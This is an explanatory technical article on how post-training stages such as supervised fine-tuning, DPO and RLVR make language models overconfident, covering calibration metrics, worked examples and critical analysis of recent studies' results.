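# Training language models against confident errors: effects on calibration, hedging and abstention

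## What confidence, calibration and hedging are, and how they are measured

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers train such models further to answer questions. A *confident error* is a wrong answer to which the model assigns high confidence.

When asked for the capital of Saskatchewan, the open model Qwen3-8B answered "Saskatoon" with a confidence of 0.987 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correct answer is Regina. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this case among many confident errors, which it defines as wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more. Such errors are especially harmful because a common safeguard, sending low-confidence answers to a human for checking, misses them.

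Several training methods now target confident errors and reduce their number, but the number can fall for different reasons. Training may have taught the model to give low confidence where it is likely to be wrong. It may also have lowered the model's confidence in all its answers alike, or made it answer fewer questions. People who rely on the answers benefit a good deal in the first case but little in the other two.

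Most controlled experiments on training against confident errors use open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and the companies behind larger models publish little relevant data about them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of these reports included a calibration result, although OpenAI's older report on GPT-4 did.

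### Four places to read confidence

The figure of 0.987 comes from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Huang and colleagues take their geometric mean:

$$\bar p = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)^{1/T}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The resulting value is called *token-level confidence*. Without the root, it would be tiny for every long answer. In a multiple-choice test, it is simply the probability of the option letter the model picks.

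Even after taking the root, the score depends on wording. An answer of eleven tokens reaches 0.95 only if the product of its token probabilities is at least 0.57. Words like "the" and "official" have many acceptable substitutes, so they get probabilities of perhaps 0.70 to 0.85, which lowers the mean even if the model is just as sure of the name. A model that learns to reply in full sentences can therefore make fewer measured confident errors without being any less sure of its answers.

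A second reading comes from asking the model about its own answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, let a model answer a question, put the answer back into a new prompt as a "proposed answer", and offered two options, (A) True and (B) False. The probability on (A) is *P(True)*. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compute it from the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities:

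$$P(\text{True}) = \sigma(\ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}}), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples, and that adding examples improved calibration.

*Verbalized confidence* is the confidence a model states in its reply, either as a number ("90% sure") or in words. *Hedging* is expressing doubt in words, as when the model answers "Saskatoon" and adds that it is not certain. To score words, researchers have to map them to numbers, for instance by assigning a fixed probability to each of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". This mapping is crude, but the text of the reply is the only evidence of confidence that a chatbot user sees.

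A model *abstains* when it declines to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". Unlike a hedged answer, an abstention is neither right nor wrong, so it needs its own measures. A model may fail to abstain even when told to answer only if it knows. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave DeepSeek-V3 that instruction and asked for Kalai's birthday. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Since the dates differed, the model must have spread its probability over several of them, but it never abstained.

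The two measures of confidence in that example disagree, and such disagreements can be large. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) put the same questions to five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in several formats. When asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. On 26.8% of those same questions, they declined to answer when the prompt allowed it and announced a penalty for errors. A claim that training changed "the model's confidence" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how confidence was measured.

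### The stages of training

Training on a very large body of text produces a *base model*, which can continue text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. All later training is called *post-training*, and it consists mostly of four methods.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model on instructions paired with example answers, raising the probability of each token in those answers. The model learns the format, length and tone of a reply. It learns from each example even if the base model had not already absorbed the fact in it.

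In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they will prefer. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. The procedure includes a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026).

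*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but drops the reward model. Each training item is a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and training minimises the average over all items of

$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w)-r(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad r(y)=\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $r(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response $y$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before, and $\beta$ a constant that sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. The expression shrinks as the preferred response gains probability, relative to the frozen copy, over the rejected one. RLHF and DPO together go by the name of *preference optimization*.

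*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) bases the reward on an automatic check instead of human preferences. For example, a program compares the model's final answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem, or runs the model's code against tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

Developers combine these methods in sequence. Tülu 3, an open family built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, was trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Its developers published the weights after each stage, so anyone can measure the model's confidence at each one. In their standard form, the four methods don't compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. RLVR gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model's confidence is 0.51 or 0.99, and right-or-wrong grading gives "I don't know" the same reward as an error.

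### Measures of confidence

A model that answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and states 90% confidence every time is overconfident. Common measures describe this overconfidence in different ways.

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as perfect when, for every level $p$, a share $p$ of the predictions made with confidence $p$ are correct. No finite test can check every level, so researchers sort answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*:

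$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

$B_m$ is bin number $m$, $N$ is the number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. The example model's answers all fall in one bin, with accuracy 0.60 and average confidence 0.90, so its ECE is 0.30.

ECE depends on the choice of bins, so values from different studies may not be directly comparable. Guo and colleagues divided the confidence scale into bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions in each bin. In one comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, the same signal on the same 842 questions had an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

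The *Brier score* does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The example model scores $0.6 \times 0.1^2 + 0.4 \times 0.9^2 = 0.33$. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability.

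*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the level of the numbers. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac12 \Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

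Perfect separation gives 1 and pure chance 0.5. A model that always states 90% produces nothing but ties, so it scores 0.5.

The Brier score reflects calibration and discrimination at once, and a decomposition from weather forecasting, which Ghosh and colleagues apply to language models, pulls the two apart. When all answers in a bin share the same confidence, it holds exactly:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{N}(\text{acc}_m-\overline{\text{acc}})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\overline{\text{acc}}\,(1-\overline{\text{acc}})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

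Reliability measures calibration error as ECE does, but with the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin squared. Resolution is larger when accuracy differs more between bins, as it does when confidence is a useful signal. The last term depends only on the overall accuracy $\overline{\text{acc}}$. For the example model, the sum is $0.09 - 0 + 0.24 = 0.33$.

For a model that can abstain, two more quantities matter:

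$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{questions asked}}, \qquad \text{accuracy on answered} = \frac{\text{right answers}}{\text{questions answered}}$$

Accuracy on answered questions and coverage are each easy to improve alone. A model that answers only the question it is most likely to get right will usually have very high accuracy, and a model that answers every question has full coverage. A model that always abstains makes no errors, but its accuracy on answered questions is undefined.

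### Rescaling confidence without retraining

Some miscalibration needs no training to fix. *Temperature scaling* divides all logits by one number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. Researchers choose $T$ on a set of labelled questions by minimising the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct option. This fits only one number and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%.

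Because $T$ is positive, temperature scaling keeps the options for each question in the same order, so the model's choice and accuracy don't change. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. With two options, as in P(True), the ranking of confidence across questions also stays the same, and so does AUROC. With more options, that ranking can change. Suppose a model gives its top option 0.55 on one question, with nearly all the rest on one other option, and 0.58 on another question, with 0.14 on each of three other options. At $T=2$, the top probabilities become about 0.52 and 0.40, which reverses their order. This change in ranking adds no new information about which answers are right.

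Temperature scaling also works on language models after post-training, at least sometimes. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model was badly overconfident, and that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that adjusting a single temperature could not correct.

Stated confidence can be recalibrated in a similar way. *Isotonic regression* fits a non-decreasing step function from the stated numbers to observed accuracy. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), it reduced the ECE of four models' stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to 0.032 or less. However, the AUROC of that stated confidence was only 0.53 to 0.60, and recalibration does not make stated confidence better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect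 ones.

### Three ways to lose confident errors

The earlier model gets 60 of 100 questions right and always states 90% confidence. If a confident error is a wrong answer stated with at least 90% confidence, the model makes 40 of them. Three different training methods could turn it into three successors.

Successor A answers every question and always states 60% confidence. Successor B abstains on 50 questions picked at random and still states 90% on the other 50, of which 30 would be right on average. Successor C answers every question, stating 90% on 60 answers, of which 55 are right, and 10% on the other 40, of which 5 are right.

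| | Original | A: always 60% | B: random abstention | C: two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | 40 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Right answers given | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy on answered | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

*ECE, Brier score and AUROC cover answered questions only.*

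Successor A is the best choice by number of confident errors alone, because it has none, and its ECE is also perfect. But it gives every answer the same confidence, so users can't tell which answers are more doubtful, and a filter set at any threshold passes either all 100 answers or none. Dividing the original model's log-odds by a temperature of about 5.4 would produce successor A without any training, since it lowers confidence from 90% (log-odds of 2.20) to 60% (0.41).

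Something close to A occurs in real measurements. On the 842 questions where Ghosh and colleagues had all their signals, the models were right 28% of the time. Recalibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, against 0.068 for agreement among ten sampled answers, another estimate of how sure a model is. Stated confidence had the lower ECE because it stayed near the average accuracy, but its resolution was half that of agreement (0.032 against 0.064). Agreement therefore had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Training can have a similar effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration, and ECE fell but AUROC did not rise.

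Successor B makes half as many confident errors as the original model, but it also gives half as many right answers, and it does no better on the questions it still answers. *PROOF* (2026) reports a more extreme case, using a test that mixes real questions with traps on which every substantive option is false. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct avoided most errors on the traps by choosing "I don't know" on 97.84% of them. But it also chose "I don't know" on most of the real questions, and its accuracy was 6.58%, below chance.

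Prompting a model to abstain can work worse than having it abstain at random. Huang and colleagues told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. On 4,422 questions, its confident errors fell by 5.6%, from 324 to 306, but it also lost 34.8% of its right answers. Random abstention would have removed about the same share of each.

Only successor C's confidence helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. There are $60 \times 40 = 2400$ pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in $55 \times 35 = 1925$ of them, the two tie in 450, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 25. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is $(1925 + 225)/2400 \approx 0.90$. The Brier score improves by 0.09 from the original model to A, entirely through better reliability, and by another 0.15 from A to C, almost entirely through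 better resolution. A user who accepts only the answers C gives with 90% confidence gets 60 answers, 55 of them right, which is an accuracy of 92% at a coverage of 60%.

The example yields three tests for any method that claims to reduce confident errors. The first is *calibration*, or whether the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks. The second is *discrimination*, or whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than before. The third is how many right answers are lost, either because the model abstains or because its confidence falls below the threshold at which someone would accept them. Successor A fails the second test, and B fails all three.

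How much weight calibration and discrimination each deserve is open to argument. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider discrimination less useful in deployment, since AUROC doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy. This is a fair concern, because a model that stated 99% where C states 90%, and 95% where C states 10%, would keep C's AUROC of 0.90 but have an ECE of 0.37, and a reader would take every answer as nearly certain. A developer with labelled questions could repair that model by rescaling its confidence, which would not work for A. But the repair assumes that the labelled questions resemble those the model will meet. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model on trivia to predict whether it would answer correctly, then tested it on arithmetic. It discriminated very well between questions it could and couldn't answer (AUROC 0.93), but its Brier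 score was 0.194. When the training tasks included arithmetic, AUROC rose modestly to 0.99, while the Brier score improved much more, to 0.042. Calibration seems to transfer less well than discrimination, so a good ECE on familiar questions is weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

Any limit on how many right answers a safeguard may lose is a judgement about how harmful wrong answers are compared with missing ones. Huang and colleagues require a safeguard to keep at least 97% of the right answers. Successor C, filtered at 90%, keeps 55 of 60, or 92%, and would fail. Rejecting it for that reason would make little sense in a setting where one wrong answer does more harm than several missing ones.

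## How ordinary post-training produces confident errors

Base models are usually fairly well calibrated, and post-training tends to make them overconfident. The first evidence came from comparing models before and after all of post-training. Kadavath and colleagues studied an RLHF model whose calibration they largely restored by adjusting a single temperature. OpenAI's GPT-4 report compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions and found that the two matched closely before post-training but not afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite that report as evidence that post-training can hurt calibration even while accuracy improves. Neither the GPT-4 report nor the study by Kadavath and colleagues showed which stage of post-training was responsible.

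*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined the training stages of LLaMA-7B, an early open model, separately. It measured ECE on three tasks: continuing ordinary text, producing the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Supervised fine-tuning generally worsened calibration while accuracy stayed about the same, and longer training usually worsened calibration more. Alpaca, a dataset that a GPT model generated from 175 human-written tasks, worsened calibration more than an equally large sample of conversations written by volunteers.

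The training loss could explain this pattern. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the next token, which is a proper scoring rule. A model minimizes this loss on a huge and varied body of text by matching the true frequencies, but on a small set that it sees several times, it can lower the loss further by putting nearly all its probability on the exact tokens in the examples. Zhu and colleagues found less damage to calibration when they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. With LoRA, further passes through the data often changed ECE by only about 0.001.

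Zhu and colleagues found that RLHF did not significantly worsen the fine-tuned model's calibration any further. This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless, because they ran this stage with LoRA, which they had found to protect calibration, and because three passes of fine-tuning on Alpaca had already worsened the model's calibration.

### Five base models and their instruct versions

The largest recent comparison is by Huang and colleagues. They tested five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and their instruct versions, which developers release for use as assistants, on 22,267 factual questions. PopQA, which includes many obscure people and places, supplied 12,509 of the questions, and the quiz collection TriviaQA supplied the other 9,758. Huang and colleagues measured confidence at the token level and set the cut-off for a confident error at 0.95.

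| Model | Confident errors, base → instruct | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

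*The third column follows from the published counts of right and wrong answers at 0.95 or above.*

Confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the instruct models as in the base models. Part of that increase came from a general rise in confidence, since confident right answers also became more common, rising from 1,406 to 4,996 in Llama-3.1-8B. The third column accounts for this by giving the share of confident answers that were wrong. If a model is calibrated, at most one in twenty of its answers above 0.95 should be wrong. All five base models were within that limit, but the instruct models' share was between one in ten and one in four. The larger Qwen model made more confident errors than the smaller one.

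Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as factually wrong, so faulty grading does not explain the result. In 44% of these errors, the model had named something closely related to the right answer, such as Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré as the author of a spy novel. In another 32%, it had named a better-known or more typical example, such as Saskatoon instead of Regina.

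### The rise from stage to stage

Unlike the five pairs, Tülu 3's published checkpoints, one per stage, can show which stage caused the damage. Huang and colleagues asked all four checkpoints the same 22,267 questions, again with a cut-off of 0.95.

| Tülu 3 checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
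| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4.1% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8.1% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13.5% | 1.94 |

*The second and third columns are shares of all questions.*

Every stage added confident errors. SFT quadrupled them, the largest relative increase, and DPO caused the largest absolute increase. The answers averaged about three tokens at all four stages, so changes in length cannot explain the rise.

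Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. A value of 3.63 corresponds to an even choice among about 38 tokens, and 1.94 to one among about 7. Since Tülu 3's short replies mostly consist of the answer itself, the fall in entropy suggests that the model concentrates its probability on fewer answers after each stage.

A second series of checkpoints, from Mistral-7B to the chat model Zephyr, is harder to interpret. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The drop was an effect of wording, because the SFT model replied in sentences of about ten tokens, and the average token probability of such sentences rarely reaches 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.80, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). Huang and colleagues also measured first-token entropy, which does not depend on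 length, and found that it fell at both stages. But the first token of a full-sentence reply may be a word like "The", so low entropy there is poor evidence that the model is certain of the fact.

The gradient of each loss helps explain the difference between SFT and DPO. In SFT, the upward push on the correct token's logit is one minus the token's probability, so it fades as that probability approaches 1. Varied human wording also keeps many of these probabilities well below 1. DPO rewards an ever larger gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, and if raters or reward models favour confident wording, the preference data add to the effect.

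### Why rewarding correct answers raises confidence

RLVR also produces confident errors. It rewards only correct answers, but the reward is the same at any confidence, and a small example shows how this drives confidence up.

Suppose a model meets many questions that it cannot tell apart. Answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$, and $q(a)$ the share of questions for which $a$ is right. Pre-training and RLVR then have different goals:

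$$\text{pre-training: minimise } -\sum_a q(a)\ln \pi(a), \qquad \text{RLVR: maximise } \sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)$$

The first expression is lowest when $\pi = q$, so the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and is calibrated. The second is highest when the model always answers A. That raises its accuracy on sampled answers from 52% ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$) to 60%. It also raises its confidence in A from 0.6 to 1, although A is still wrong for 40% of the questions.

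Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits this effect but need not prevent it. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on the divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$, the best policy is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{q(a)/\lambda}$$

If the starting model is calibrated and $\lambda = 0.05$, the confidence in A still rises to about 0.99.

A particular algorithm can make matters worse. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) samples several responses to the same question and compares their rewards. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the score

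$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and training raises the probability of responses with positive scores and lowers that of the others. The division by the standard deviation is the *normalisation step*. With rewards of 0 and 1, it multiplies the update by 2 when half the responses are right and by about 10 when 99% are right. The push therefore stays strong when the model is already close to giving the same answer every time.

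When the task is to state a probability, normalisation can do more than speed up training: it can change which probability the model learns to state. Consider an event that happens 70% of the time. The model forecasts a probability $f$ and receives the negative Brier score, $-(f-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Raising $f$ by a small amount $d$ changes the reward by $+2(1-f)d$ if the event happens and by $-2fd$ if it does not. On average the change is

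$$0.7 \times 2(1-f)d - 0.3 \times 2fd = 2(0.7-f)\,d$$

This is zero at $f = 0.7$, so without normalisation the model learns the correct forecast.

GRPO compares several forecasts of the same event. If they lie close to $f$ with a spread of $s$, the standard deviation of their rewards is about $2(1-f)s$ when the event happens and $2fs$ when it does not. Dividing by it turns the two changes into $+d/s$ and $-d/s$, and their average is

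$$0.7\,\frac{d}{s} - 0.3\,\frac{d}{s} = 0.4\,\frac{d}{s}$$

The forecast $f$ has dropped out. Training keeps pushing it upwards even after it passes 0.7, because a rare, large penalty now counts no more than a frequent, small gain. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) traced the overconfidence of models trained with GRPO to this normalisation step. Leaving out the normalisation restores the correct forecast in this example, but it would not stop a plain right-or-wrong reward from concentrating probability on answer A.

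### The chat template, and counts that do not match

Instruct models normally receive a question inside a *chat template*, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The template itself could make a model more confident. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to a related finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Huang and colleagues tested three instruct models with and without the template.

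| Model | Base | Instruct, with template | Instruct, without template | Share of the increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

*Confident errors on 22,267 questions, at a cut-off of 0.95.*

Without the template, the instruct models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. But removing the template eliminated about half of the increase over the base model in Mistral-7B and most of it in the other two models, so Huang and colleagues' counts do not support their conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the increase.

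The prompts also differed in more than the template. The prompt for the base models asked for only the name and included two worked examples, while the published prompt for the instruct models without a template did neither. The instruct models may therefore have given longer replies, which would make a mean of 0.95 harder to reach. If so, the changed weights could matter more than the last column suggests.

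Another problem is that the counts in this test differ from those in the main comparison, although the questions and the cut-off are the same. Mistral-7B goes from 97 to 1,366 confident errors in the main comparison but from 63 to 1,630 here. Qwen3-8B goes from 50 to 1,768 in the main comparison but from 92 to 924 here. Chance cannot explain the differences, because the models always gave their most probable answer. Huang and colleagues give no reason, but results from different models or set-ups appear to have been mixed up.

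The counts in the template test match the totals of a separate breakdown by dataset, which lists Mistral-7B-Instruct with an accuracy of 47.6%, 8,973 confident right answers and 1,630 confident errors. Elsewhere, the paper reports the same three figures for this model after an extra round of DPO, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.

Other entries in the breakdown are doubtful too. It lists 6,690 confident right answers for the Llama-3.1-8B base model, against 1,406 in the main comparison and about 1,445 in the Tülu 3 series. For the Mistral base model on PopQA, it lists a Brier score of 0.182, but the counts and ECE in the same row imply a score of at most about 0.14. The breakdown also shows post-training raising accuracy in every model, although accuracy falls in all five pairs of the main comparison.

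The main comparison and the Tülu 3 series agree much better with each other, although the Llama-3.1-8B base model makes 38 confident errors in the first and 63 in the second. They are the better evidence for how much confident errors increase. The template test supports only the weaker claim that some of the increase remains without a template.

### Sharpening or lost information

Post-training could produce confident errors in two ways. It might only sharpen the model's probabilities, keeping answers in roughly the same order of confidence, and a higher temperature would then largely undo the change. Or it might destroy information about which answers are right, and rescaling the probabilities could not restore that information.

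The best evidence for sharpening comes from *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which studied four open post-training recipes for models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon used 500 multiple-choice questions from a corrected version of MMLU, each with its options in four different orders, and measured overconfidence as the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy. From SFT to preference optimization, overconfidence rose by an average of 0.093 (95% interval 0.084 to 0.101), while accuracy hardly changed.

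| Recipe | Rise in overconfidence | Best temperature, before → after | Change in ECE | Change in ECE after rescaling | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.078 | 2.19 → 3.57 | +0.084 | −0.006 | −0.015 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.135 | 1.49 → 2.66 | +0.129 | −0.004 | −0.008 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.064 | 2.13 → 3.12 | +0.062 | +0.006 | −0.016 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.094 | 1.95 → 3.14 | +0.086 | −0.015 | +0.007 |

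*All changes are from SFT to preference optimization.*

In every recipe, the models needed a higher temperature after preference optimization, and rescaling removed nearly all of the added calibration error. AUROC changed by less than 0.02. On this task, preference optimization therefore made the models more confident overall without making their confidence much less informative.

In three of the recipes, the final released version had also gone through RLVR, and its overconfidence rose slightly further, by 0.009 in OLMo 3, 0.022 in Tülu 3 and 0.033 in OLMo 2. These increases were considerably smaller than those from preference optimization. The overconfidence of SmolLM3's final version, a merge of several models, fell slightly.

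The comparison leaves out the step from base model to SFT. The best temperatures after SFT were already well above 1, so those models were overconfident before preference optimization began. The four recipes are also related, since three of them share essentially the same preference data. Tülu 3 also has a measurement problem. After DPO, the four option letters together received less than half of the probability in 37% of cases, so in those cases the model would usually have begun its reply with something else. On the 125 questions where the letters received at least half of the probability both before and after DPO, the rise was almost the same, at 0.066.

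Multiple-choice tests might hide a loss that appears when models have to produce their own answers. Moon also asked models 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA and PopQA and measured how well P(True) separated right from wrong answers. From SFT to the final version, its AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.81 in OLMo 3 and from 0.70 to 0.75 in Tülu 3. It barely changed in SmolLM3 and fell from 0.70 to 0.66 in OLMo 2. These results show no general loss. However, P(True) comes from a separate question about a finished answer, so it could stay informative even if the answer's own token probabilities did not.

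Huang and colleagues report an apparently severe loss with *semantic entropy*, which groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Its AUROC was 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for instruct models, close to guessing.

The two numbers probably describe different sets of answers. The 0.78 comes without detailed results. The 0.51 is close to the reported AUROCs for agreement among samples (0.54 in Mistral-7B and 0.52 in the Qwen model), which cover only answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more. Almost any measure discriminates worse within such a narrow band. Successor C in the earlier example has an AUROC of 0.90 over all its answers, but the answers it gives with 90% confidence all tie, so the AUROC among them is 0.5.

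Agreement among samples is an especially poor way to detect errors within this band. A three-token answer with a mean token probability of 0.95 has a total probability of 86%, so most samples will repeat it whether it is right or wrong. Token-level confidence did better on the same answers, with an AUROC of 0.66 in Mistral-7B and 0.72 in Qwen. When Huang and colleagues discarded the least confident fifth of the high-confidence answers, accuracy on the rest rose from 74.6% to 77.7% in Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% in Qwen. This modest gain shows that token-level confidence carries some information about errors even among the answers the models are surest of.

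Their counts for Tülu 3 are also consistent with training that only sharpens a fixed ranking of answers. In that case, each stage would push the next most reliable answers above the 0.95 threshold, and the share of errors among the newly confident answers would start low and rise gradually. Of the net addition to Tülu 3's confident answers, 12% were wrong after SFT, 17% after DPO and 24% after RLVR.

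Among the five pairs, the figure was 13% for Llama-3.1-8B and 14% for Mistral-Nemo-12B, which also fits. But it was 33% and 35% for the two Qwen models and 42% for Mistral-7B. If a reasonably calibrated base model gives answers confidence just below 0.95, they should be wrong much less often than that. Accuracy fell by about 8 to 11 percentage points in all five pairs, so that drop cannot explain why these three did so much worse. Their confidence probably became less informative as well as higher. The evidence is indirect, because net counts don't show answers that moved in opposite directions, and Huang and colleagues do not report AUROC over all answers before and after post-training.

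### What remains inside the network

A model may still encode information about its errors when its output probabilities no longer reflect it. A language model computes each token through a series of layers. The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show roughly what the model would have answered at that point.

Huang and colleagues used it on answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. Through the first 26 of Mistral-7B's 32 layers, the leading token was at most 0.3 logits ahead of the runner-up. Within three more layers, its lead passed 4 logits, or odds of about 55 to 1. The instruct model settled on its final token at layer 28.4 on average when it was wrong and at layer 27.3 when it was right. For the base model, the averages were 27.9 and 27.2.

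Huang and colleagues found that models settle on confident answers in the late layers, whether the answers are right or wrong. They conclude that overconfidence emerges only in those layers, but their measurements don't establish this. They selected every answer for its high final confidence, which guaranteed a large lead in the last layer. The base model, which makes few confident errors, settled at nearly the same depth. They also report in an appendix that by layer 16, entropy was already much lower in the instruct model than in the base model.

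A second experiment gives better evidence about whether knowledge was lost. The researchers trained linear classifiers, or *probes*, to distinguish confident right answers from confident wrong ones using the activity in a single layer. At layer 31, the probe had an AUROC of 0.809 for the model labelled as the Mistral-7B base and 0.804 after ten rounds of DPO. At layer 16, the corresponding values were 0.753 and 0.774. The test used 2,000 confident errors, far more than the base model makes, so many of them must have come from another checkpoint. Even so, the internal signal was about as strong after ten rounds of DPO as before. Apparently, much of the information the network encodes about its errors is not reflected in its stated probabilities, and further training might be able to change that.

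The clearest decline in how well token probabilities predict correctness is in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. Moon tested two from the OLMo 3 family, using the average log-probability of the final answer's tokens to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUROC was 0.45 on 100 questions for one model and 0.55 on 200 questions for the other, compared with 0.89 for the base model's direct answers to the same questions.

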